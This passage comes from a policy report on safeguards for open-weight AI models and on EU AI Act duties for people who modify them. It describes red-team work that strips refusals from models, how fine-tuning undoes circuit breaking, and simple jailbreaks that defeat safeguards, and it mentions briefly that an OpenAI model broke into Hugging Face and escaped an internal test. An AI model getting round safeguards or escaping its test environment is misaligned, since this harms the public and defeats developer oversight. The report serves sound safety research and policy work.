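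Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training system. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

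They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It beat the human expert baseline on written questions about biological threats, but not on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser, so the extra biology training seems to have contributed less.

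The cyber version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it would have needed an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

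OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released version. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their test. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. But a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did, because their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing open-weight models, because a series of small additions could eventually reach a dangerous level.

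Another reason for caution is that OpenAI was assessing its own model and wanted to release it. The test also reflects only the training methods and data available at the time, while the weights stay available as both improve. A worst-case test of one model also can't replace tests of later ones. In August 2025, no model in the comparison could get through a simple simulated network unaided. By the following summer, GLM-5.2 was completing eleven steps of AISI's much longer attack.

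As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Developers can use *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) to evaluate the hidden dangers of open models, but there is no standard procedure, and results can change a lot with the fine-tuning settings. Casper and colleagues worry that testing only the unmodified model gives developers an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well but are easy to remove.

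### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusal training fails because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed documents about dangerous biology from some models' training data and left one model's data unfiltered.

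Their filter first searches every document for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which is more than 90% of the data. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones.

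To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

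More importantly, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could teach the models what filtering had left out. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of this kind of text over 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best existing safeguards. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not weaken the effect of filtering.

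Ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or around $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands, but they think the real obstacle is finding good training material. The question set and its accompanying texts cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous text should be harder to obtain. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

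Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

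| What the attacker or user does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on harmless text | Still protects | Soon stops protecting |
| Trains the model on the missing biology | Protects for up to 10,000 steps | Stops protecting much sooner |
| Puts the missing information in the prompt | Does not protect | Protects |
| Does both of the last two | Does not protect | Does not protect |

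How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may offer little extra help. But an AI agent can now search the web and combine many sources. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical information better than novices do. A model that knows no biology may likewise search badly, which would preserve some of the protection, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

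OpenAI's experience looks less encouraging. It filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. But gpt-oss could still learn from much of that material, so this is weak evidence about near-complete removal. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may be sensitive to how a developer does it. Developers often don't state in their model cards how much data they removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

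Filtering seems to work best against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Removing toxic text from training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn toxic, probably because producing abuse requires no special facts. Filtering may work especially badly against hacking, because defenders or ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3's hacking largely through practice in simulated environments, which filtering documents would not prevent.

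### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can instead try to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore its dangerous abilities. Circuit breaking is one such method, and others simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model to withstand it. Unlearning methods try to erase particular knowledge from the model.

So far these methods have done much better in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack the same models, the best last for several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. This may be partly because a method trained against a narrow range of attacks can fail against others. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

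O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology, so that an attacker would have to correct its errors as well as fill its gaps. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with mistakes and mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect text taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

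Several of the sixteen open problems that Casper and colleagues describe concern whether this kind of protection is achievable at all. Researchers don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering, or whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. They also have no safeguard that both works against supplied information and survives fine-tuning. Most studies test only fine-tuning attacks, so resistance to merging, quantization and other changes is largely untested. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome. They are unsure whether removal can be made burdensome enough to be useful.

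### Which safeguards need the developer

Filters, monitoring, account bans and patches require someone to control the model. Whoever runs a copy can do some of this work with separate tools such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which The Next Web describes as a small open-weight model for screening text and images. A conscientious business can add such a tool to its own copy of GLM-5.3, but an attacker can run the model without one.

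Refusals, unlearning and the effects of filtered training data are all in the weights, so they are copied with the model. In an open-weight model, refusals still stop people who neither modify it nor look for an altered version. Of these measures, only data filtering has good evidence of surviving thousands of steps of hostile training, and that evidence comes from small models and one area of biology. So the second premise is reasonable for closed models, but for open-weight models it fails almost entirely outside that area.

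Some forms of release fall between closed and open. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's, and locking a model to particular hardware. Both would let the developer keep some control, but neither counts as open-weight release because the user could not run the full model independently. Casper and colleagues consider these options mainly as temporary stages that let a developer watch how people use a model before publishing its weights.

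Data filtering is the most durable safeguard available, but its timing creates a difficulty for regulators. A developer can add refusals in the last weeks before release, but it has to filter the data before the main training begins. If the filter missed something, the developer may have to train the model again from scratch. By the time a regulator receives the finished model and its safety report, filtering is either already in place or very expensive to add. A regulator that wants open-weight models to have robust safeguards, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, would therefore need to raise the matter before training starts.

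## When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The third premise assumes that modifiers who add serious risk come under supervision themselves. In the EU, this depends on whether they count as providers. The AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A modifier has duties under this part of the Act only if it becomes the provider of the modified model. It then answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

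According to recital 97 of the EU AI Act, people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but no article specifies how much modification makes someone the provider of a new model. The European Commission addressed this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary, reports that the Commission approved the text in July 2025 and formally adopted it in November. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

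The rules on modifiers do not seem to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images, but nothing about people who modify general-purpose models.

### The test and its indicator

In the Commission's view, most modifications shouldn't make the modifier a provider. Its approach borrows from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. A modifier becomes the provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Generality is the range of tasks the model can do competently. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

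Applying that test properly would mean evaluating the model before and after the change. The Commission therefore adds an indicator that is easier to check, the one-third threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Because the threshold is only an indicator, a modifier who stays below it could in principle still become a provider by making a model much more dangerous. A modifier could also exceed it and argue that nothing significant had changed.

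The European Commission hasn't kept the distinction between the indicator and the rule clear. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, which treats the indicator as the rule. The FAQ warns that the compute figure for identifying a general-purpose model is not absolute, but has no such warning about the figure for modifiers. Yet the Commission's page introducing the guidelines, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the rule as covering "significant modifications" and gives no figure.

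The guidelines support the broader reading, since they call the threshold "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. But a company that had relied on the FAQ would have a fair complaint if the AI Office pursued it over a small fine-tune. Until a decision or a judgment settles this, most modifiers below the threshold will probably assume they have no duties as providers, and the AI Office would have to justify an exception.

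Regulators could also apply the test more directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers two ways to measure a change in a model's behaviour. One compares the original and modified models' capability profiles, or their answers to the same questions. The other uses proxies such as the amount of computation and data used in fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that the research series containing this study informed its guidelines, so it chose a proxy knowing there was an alternative.

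Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether the modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. This would be closer to the Commission's own test than compute alone, but someone would have to run the check on modifications that currently need only a calculation.

### Who counts as a modifier

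The one-third threshold applies only to downstream modifiers, who are separate from the original provider and don't act on its behalf. When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. Z.ai's duties for GLM-5.2 would therefore continue with GLM-5.3. If another company had made the same improvement, the Commission would have to assess whether that company had become a provider.

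When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the Commission decides case by case which of them modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the thousands of organisations that customise OpenAI's models through Microsoft's service may not count as modifiers. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model controls their own copy, so there is much less doubt that they modified it.

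A modifier must also place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Uploading it to a public hub can be enough, and the person who uploads it is the provider, not the hub. Building it into an app can also be enough, as can using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others. But a criminal who alters a model and keeps it for private use does not place it on the market, and so would not become a provider however much computation the change took.

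### Why the threshold is relative

The Commission measures the modification against the original model because the same change costs more on a larger model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust its weights. For a model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

If a modifier trains the whole model on m further tokens, the modification takes about 6 × P × m operations. It passes the threshold when

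6 × P × m > (6 × P × D) / 3, which simplifies to m > D / 3.

Because the number of parameters cancels out, a modifier doing ordinary fine-tuning crosses the one-third threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The Commission's preliminary guidelines from spring 2025 used an absolute threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Someone training a model with a billion parameters would reach that threshold after 500 billion tokens, but with a trillion parameters they would reach it after only 500 million. A fixed threshold would have caught many more modifications of the largest models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. In the final version, the Commission says it aims to treat models equally whatever their size.

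Models are still treated unequally if their developers trained them for different lengths of time. The annex to the guidelines includes a small model trained on 36 trillion tokens and a larger one trained on 12 trillion. A modifier could train the first on up to 12 trillion more tokens without passing the threshold, but the second on only 4 trillion more.

The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by saying it expects a modification of that size to change a model enough that regulators and other businesses need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which makes the Act's copyright duties relevant. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. These are sensible reasons for having a threshold, but the guidelines contain no measurements showing that a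 third is a better choice than a tenth.

### A worked example

Consider a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. "Active" means that the model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, as many large models now do. The Commission gives its formula for models that use all their parameters every time, and the usual adaptation is to count only the active ones. The model's training compute is then

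6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A third of that is 1.1 × 10^24, which corresponds to 5 trillion tokens of further training. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, a substantial collection of specialist documents, uses about 2.2 × 10^19, or roughly 1/50,000 of the threshold.

The guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example uses Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. On those figures, the 100-million-token fine-tune takes about 12 chip-hours, while reaching the threshold takes more than 600,000. At three dollars per chip-hour, the fine-tune would cost under $40 and reaching the threshold would cost nearly $2 million.

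Estimates only need to be accurate to within 30%. That makes no difference to a modifier 50,000 times below the threshold, but it allows a lot of leeway close to it. A modifier who estimates both figures could report a third when the true share was anywhere from about 18% to 62%.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, it counts more operations, including making synthetic training data, unless that data is public. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a stronger model whose outputs the company distils.

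When someone merges several models by combining their weights, the Commission counts the computation that went into all of them towards the total for the result. It doesn't explain whether one model's training also counts as computation "used for the modification" of another. If so, a person could pass the one-third threshold by merging two large models on a home computer without doing any training.

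### When the original compute is unknown

Modifiers don't always know how much computation the original developer used for training. They can see the number of parameters in the weights, but they usually have to get the number of training tokens from the developer. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the amount of computation, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

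| Original model | Training compute | Threshold if the modifier knows this figure | Threshold if the modifier can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model from the worked example | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Very large systemic-risk model | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Smaller model that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

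For the very large model, the threshold is 20 times lower for a modifier who lacks the figure. Two companies could make the same change to the same model, and only the one without the figure would become a provider. For the model in the worked example, the threshold is 33 times lower, so 150 billion tokens of further training would be enough instead of 5 trillion.

The fallback is usually the stricter rule, so modifiers have a reason to look for the real figure, and developers who want others to build on their models have a reason to publish it. The last row is the exception, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. For such a model, a modifier who doesn't know the figure has a more lenient threshold than one who does.

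### What a modifier has to do as a provider

When the modified model is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties as a provider cover only the modification. The Commission expects the modifier to keep technical documentation of the changes, give it to the AI Office on request, and provide information to businesses that want to build on the model. The modifier also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, both limited to the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there. Releasing the model as free and open source removes some of these duties.

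A modifier who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model has many more duties, because the Commission presumes that the new model is a systemic-risk model too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Recital 109 of the Act would limit a modifier's duties to the modification, but the Commission applies that limit only to ordinary models. This makes practical sense, because a modifier can't judge how dangerous a model has become by examining only the part it added. However, the modifier may have to do this work without knowing the model as well as the original developer does.

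The modifier can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. A company that had turned a general model into a narrowly specialised one might succeed. A modifier can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

Modification can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model, because the computation used to train the original counts towards the new total. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24. The addition passes the one-third threshold, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company instead added 2 × 10^23 to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, the total would still exceed 10^25, but the modification would be only 2% of the original computation. The company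 would not be a provider by the usual indicator, and the guidelines don't explain who would be responsible for the new model's systemic risk.

### Who is responsible below the threshold

The guidelines don't expressly assign responsibility for smaller downstream modifications. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that it stays with the original provider. The Commission's reasoning about foreseeability also suggests this. If large modifications need a new provider because the original one could not have foreseen their effects, that implies the original provider should have foreseen the effects of smaller ones.

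The Commission says that a modifier becomes the provider "only if" the change is significant. Orrick sees an exception where a licensee markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. That exception would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's "only if". It would also be very wide, because most people who publish a modified model do so under their own account name.

The position is even less certain when modifications build on each other, as is common on model hubs. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model using 20% of the compute used to train the original, and a second company then fine-tunes the result using the same amount. Together they have added 40%, but neither has passed the one-third threshold alone. The guidelines don't specify whether the second company should measure its compute against the original model or the version it downloaded, or whether it should count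 the first company's compute as well as its own.

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original provider test the base model under standard conditions and the modifier test the altered version in the setting where people will use it. If problems appear only in the altered version, the modification is the likely cause. They also propose a public database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would at least show a regulator who had changed what. They treat civil liability separately, arguing that whoever substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under EU product liability law.

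### Modifiers and builders of AI systems

Many companies use someone else's model without changing its weights. They build an AI system, a product that combines a model with other software. The Act sets separate duties for providers of systems, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, stresses that a system and the model inside it can have different providers. A firm that puts an unmodified model into a tool for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that apply from December 2027, but it doesn't become the provider of the model. A company that heavily modifies a model and sells an app built on it can be the provider of both the model and the system.

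AI systems have a separate rule on modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report, explains that a change to a system or its use can move it into the high-risk category and create new duties. This rule depends on use rather than training compute, so a change can trigger it without any training. It covers some dangers that the one-third threshold misses, such as a harmless chatbot turned into a tool for assessing job candidates. It does little about a model altered for hacking and published only as weights, with no system around it.

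In one situation, a builder becomes a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU market, but another company builds the model into a system and sells that system there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company then takes on the provider's duties, even though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

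### Who has passed the threshold

The Commission accepted in 2025 that few modifications might meet its criterion. It described the criterion as primarily forward-looking because it expected modifiers to use more computation over time. At least one company seems to have done so since. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, released Composer 2, a coding model it had built on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

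According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that resembled its customers' work. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported a Cursor vice-president's estimate that Kimi K2.5, the base, accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total training compute. If so, Cursor's training used about three times the compute used to train the base, or nine times the threshold.

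The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights but has a larger share of added training. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own training at 85% of the model's compute, which is 5.7 times the compute used for the original model and 17 times the one-third threshold. Cursor published this figure when it had an interest in emphasising its own contribution, and may have counted operations that the Commission would leave out. But the ratio would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Composer 2.5 to fall below the threshold.

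Composer 2.5 may also exceed 10^25 FLOP in total. Assuming Kimi K2.5 accounts for 15% of the computation, the total exceeds that level if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so it would pass that figure with about 8 trillion training tokens, roughly half the amount in the worked example. Cursor would then have all the duties for a systemic-risk model, provided it counts as the provider of a general-purpose model.

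Cursor could dispute that, because the Commission exempts models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and Cursor's technical report describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. But the Commission's examples of narrow models transcribe speech, enlarge images or play chess. Composer 2 can also search the web, write plans and answer questions, and the Commission counts computer code as a form of text. An exemption would therefore be hard to justify, though not impossible.

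Cursor might also point to how it did the training. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. This arrangement could make it unclear who controlled the weights. Still, Moonshot described the additional training as Cursor's, and nothing in the statement suggests that Cursor acted on Moonshot's behalf.

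Neither the Commission nor Cursor appears to have said publicly whether these rules apply to Composer. Cursor may not remain a modifier for long, since its *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The AI Office may have trouble noticing similar cases. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5 only after users found references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain them.

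## Modifications that add risk with little training compute

Cursor's Composer models show that a company can pass the one-third threshold, but the modifications that most worry safety researchers fall far below it. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs $1,200, which would buy about 400 chip-hours at $3 each. Reaching the threshold for the much smaller model in the worked example takes more than 600,000 chip-hours. The third premise therefore depends on whether EU law can make someone a provider for a modification that uses so little compute.

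Two conditions apply in every case. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (paragraph 62 of the European Commission's guidelines), and the modifier must place the model on the EU market (Article 3 of the AI Act).

### A hobbyist who publishes a version without refusals

Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and uploads the result to a hub. The model can do the same tasks about as well as before, so paragraph 62 makes the hobbyist a provider only if systemic risk has changed significantly. It seems obvious that the risk has changed that much, since the model will now help anyone who asks.

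But the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category. The hobbyist could therefore argue that removing safeguards doesn't add systemic risk. A court might well reject this, because Article 3(65) also defines systemic risk by its foreseeable effects, which do depend on safeguards. The argument is stronger when the original isn't a systemic-risk model, because it then has no systemic risk, in the legal sense, to change.

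The hobbyist may also not meet the market condition, because Article 3(10) covers uploading a model only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide to EU product rules for the meaning of placing on the market, and under that guide occasional supply by a hobbyist is in principle not commercial. Someone who uploads altered models every week and takes money from supporters is harder to classify. A company such as Perplexity, which published its uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 under its own name, would have little basis for claiming to be a hobbyist.

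Becoming a provider might change little anyway. If the altered model is an ordinary general-purpose model released under a free licence, Article 53(2) removes the documentation duties. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but neither makes the model safer. Only providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the danger.

Hacker and Holweg would normally treat removing refusals from the weights as a substantial modification, however little computation it took. They draw an analogy with Article 25, under which a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. Their main argument is that if an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech without becoming a provider, nobody has to assess the result, because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning. Orrick's inference that responsibility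 stays with the original provider would partly close this gap, since removing refusals is about the easiest modification to foresee.

### A firm that adds specialist biology data

A company that fine-tunes a model on 100 million tokens of biology papers and sells access to it clearly meets the market condition. The fine-tuning used only about 1/50,000 of the compute threshold in the worked example, so under paragraph 62 the company's status depends on whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly.

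Whether a modified model counts as new could depend on how the regulator measures the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles, which record how well a model copes with broad kinds of task, because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They acknowledge that this method would not count a model as new if it had improved only at a few specific tasks. Comparing the original and modified models' answers to individual questions could detect such an improvement in biology, for example, provided the regulator chose biology questions. This second method therefore looks better for detecting a dangerous speciality.

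A careful test might still find that the new training data adds little risk. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous in biology, the extra training seems to have contributed less than removing refusals and adding a browser. The same documents could have a larger effect on a model whose developer had filtered such material out. So a firm can't judge the effect of its data without knowing something about the model's original training, and the developer may not have published that information.

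### Two models merged with almost no training

A compute rule may catch too much when models are merged. Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, the cumulative total for a merged model includes the compute used to train the weights it combines. If someone merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the result is presumed to be a systemic-risk model under Article 51(2). If that person counts as its provider, the systemic-risk duties would apply even if the merged model is no better than the original two, unless the Commission accepted a challenge under Article 52(2).

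The merged model's total training compute is uncertain when both parent models are fine-tunes of the same base, as they often are. Adding their totals counts the base's training twice. Counting it once would leave the merged model at little more than 6 × 10^24, below the threshold for the presumption. The Commission doesn't say which method to use, or whether the parents' training counts as computation used for the modification.

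This arithmetic does not measure how the merge changed the model's behaviour, so a merge that weakened refusals would have the same total as one that left them intact.

### A chain of small modifications

Paragraph 63 compares each modification with "the original model", but doesn't make clear which model that is when several people modify one in turn. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's draft partly solved this. It would also have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if their modification was the one that pushed the combined training compute past 10^25 FLOP. They supported this rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development among themselves. The final guidelines don't include it.

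A developer can't avoid its obligations by giving the work to a subsidiary that follows its instructions, because paragraph 60 excludes anyone acting on the original provider's behalf. Independent modifiers are harder to deal with. One might remove the model's refusals, another might add biology knowledge and a third might improve its use of tools, without any single change looking significant.

One of the measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would add such changes together. They give a model a score Cᵢ for each of several broad abilities and define the distance between the original model (o) and the altered one (a) as

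d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|.

Suppose three modifiers in turn each raise a different ability by 0.4, and the limit on total change from the original model is 1. No modifier exceeds the limit alone, but the finished model does, with a total change of 1.2. A measure that records only the largest single change would still give 0.4.

This would show that the final model is new, but not which of the three modifiers should be held responsible for it. It would also not detect that refusals had been removed. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring propensities to future work.

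### A model distilled from another

A company that trains a new model from scratch on another model's outputs is the new model's developer, so it becomes the provider under Article 3(3) once it places the model on the EU market. Hacker and Holweg likewise consider any models that DeepSeek may have distilled from OpenAI's to be new models, even if they behave much like the originals.

It is unclear which duties apply when a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Paragraph 122 does not count the computation used to train the stronger model. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of one that took 10^26, the new model falls well below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, however much ability it has copied. Hacker and Holweg argue that such a model should be presumed to have inherited the stronger model's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

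A company can also distil a stronger model into an existing open-weight model by fine-tuning the open-weight model on the stronger model's answers. This modifies the open-weight model, so the one-third threshold applies. The stronger model's developer has neither altered nor supplied the resulting model, and nothing in the guidelines makes that developer responsible for it.

### A criminal who never supplies the model

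Someone who alters a model and keeps it for their own attacks doesn't supply it to anyone, so under Articles 3(9) and 3(10) of the AI Act they almost certainly don't place it on the market. One example in the Commission's guidelines leaves some doubt, because it covers internal processes that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". Read literally, that could include a gang's use of a model to steal people's data. But the guidelines are non-binding, and the Act requires supply in the course of a commercial activity.

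The question matters little in practice, because breaking into computers is already a crime and a duty to keep technical documentation won't deter someone willing to commit it. A criminal who rents the altered model to others does supply it, and might in theory be a provider.

Private use also creates a legal gap for lawful developers. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal research and never intended for release. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's duties as a provider covered the test in which the model escaped.

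### What the Commission would need to prove

Paragraph 62 allows the Commission to treat a modification as significant even if it used little training compute. The Commission would then have to justify departing from its own indicator, and the best evidence would be a comparison of the original and modified models. Testers would give both models the same tools and number of attempts, and measure what each can do separately from what it refuses to do.

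They should also test the original model with simple jailbreaks, because an attacker could use those without modifying the model. GLM-5.3's safeguards, for example, failed against simple techniques in most of Anthropic's simulated attempts. A version without refusals may be only somewhat more convenient for an attacker than such an original. Unfortunately, the weaker the original developer's safeguards, the harder it is to prove that removing them made a significant difference.

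A regulator can download the original and modified versions of an open-weight model and test them without anyone's cooperation. It can't do this for all of the roughly 2,500 models that appear on Hugging Face every day, so it would need to choose which to test, perhaps starting with those whose uploaders advertise them as uncensored. It may not be able to identify who uploaded a model.

Designation seems to be an alternative because it doesn't depend on compute. Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission can designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

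Designation puts a model in the systemic-risk category but doesn't determine who its provider is. To treat a hobbyist as the provider of a lightly modified model, the Commission would still have to show a significant change. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so a designation would have to rest on the original model's capabilities or the altered version's impact.

The standard also changes over time, because the Commission doesn't treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. Hacker and Holweg object that a model could then leave the category when better ones appear, without becoming any safer. This matters for open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months and stay in circulation for years. Designation is most useful for a distilled model, which has an obvious provider and may have far more ability than its training compute suggests. For a fine-tune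 that used little compute, designating the original model would probably achieve more.

### Arguments for and against the compute threshold

The threshold's main advantage is that most modifiers can apply it before they start. Someone planning to train on 100 million tokens can calculate in a minute that they are far below it. A risk-based test would first require experiments, and sometimes expert judgement about the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that measuring changes in behaviour directly could be moderately burdensome, and they leave policymakers to decide how large a change counts as significant.

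When California reviews whom its frontier AI law should cover, it must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment if the law applies to them, how complex that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

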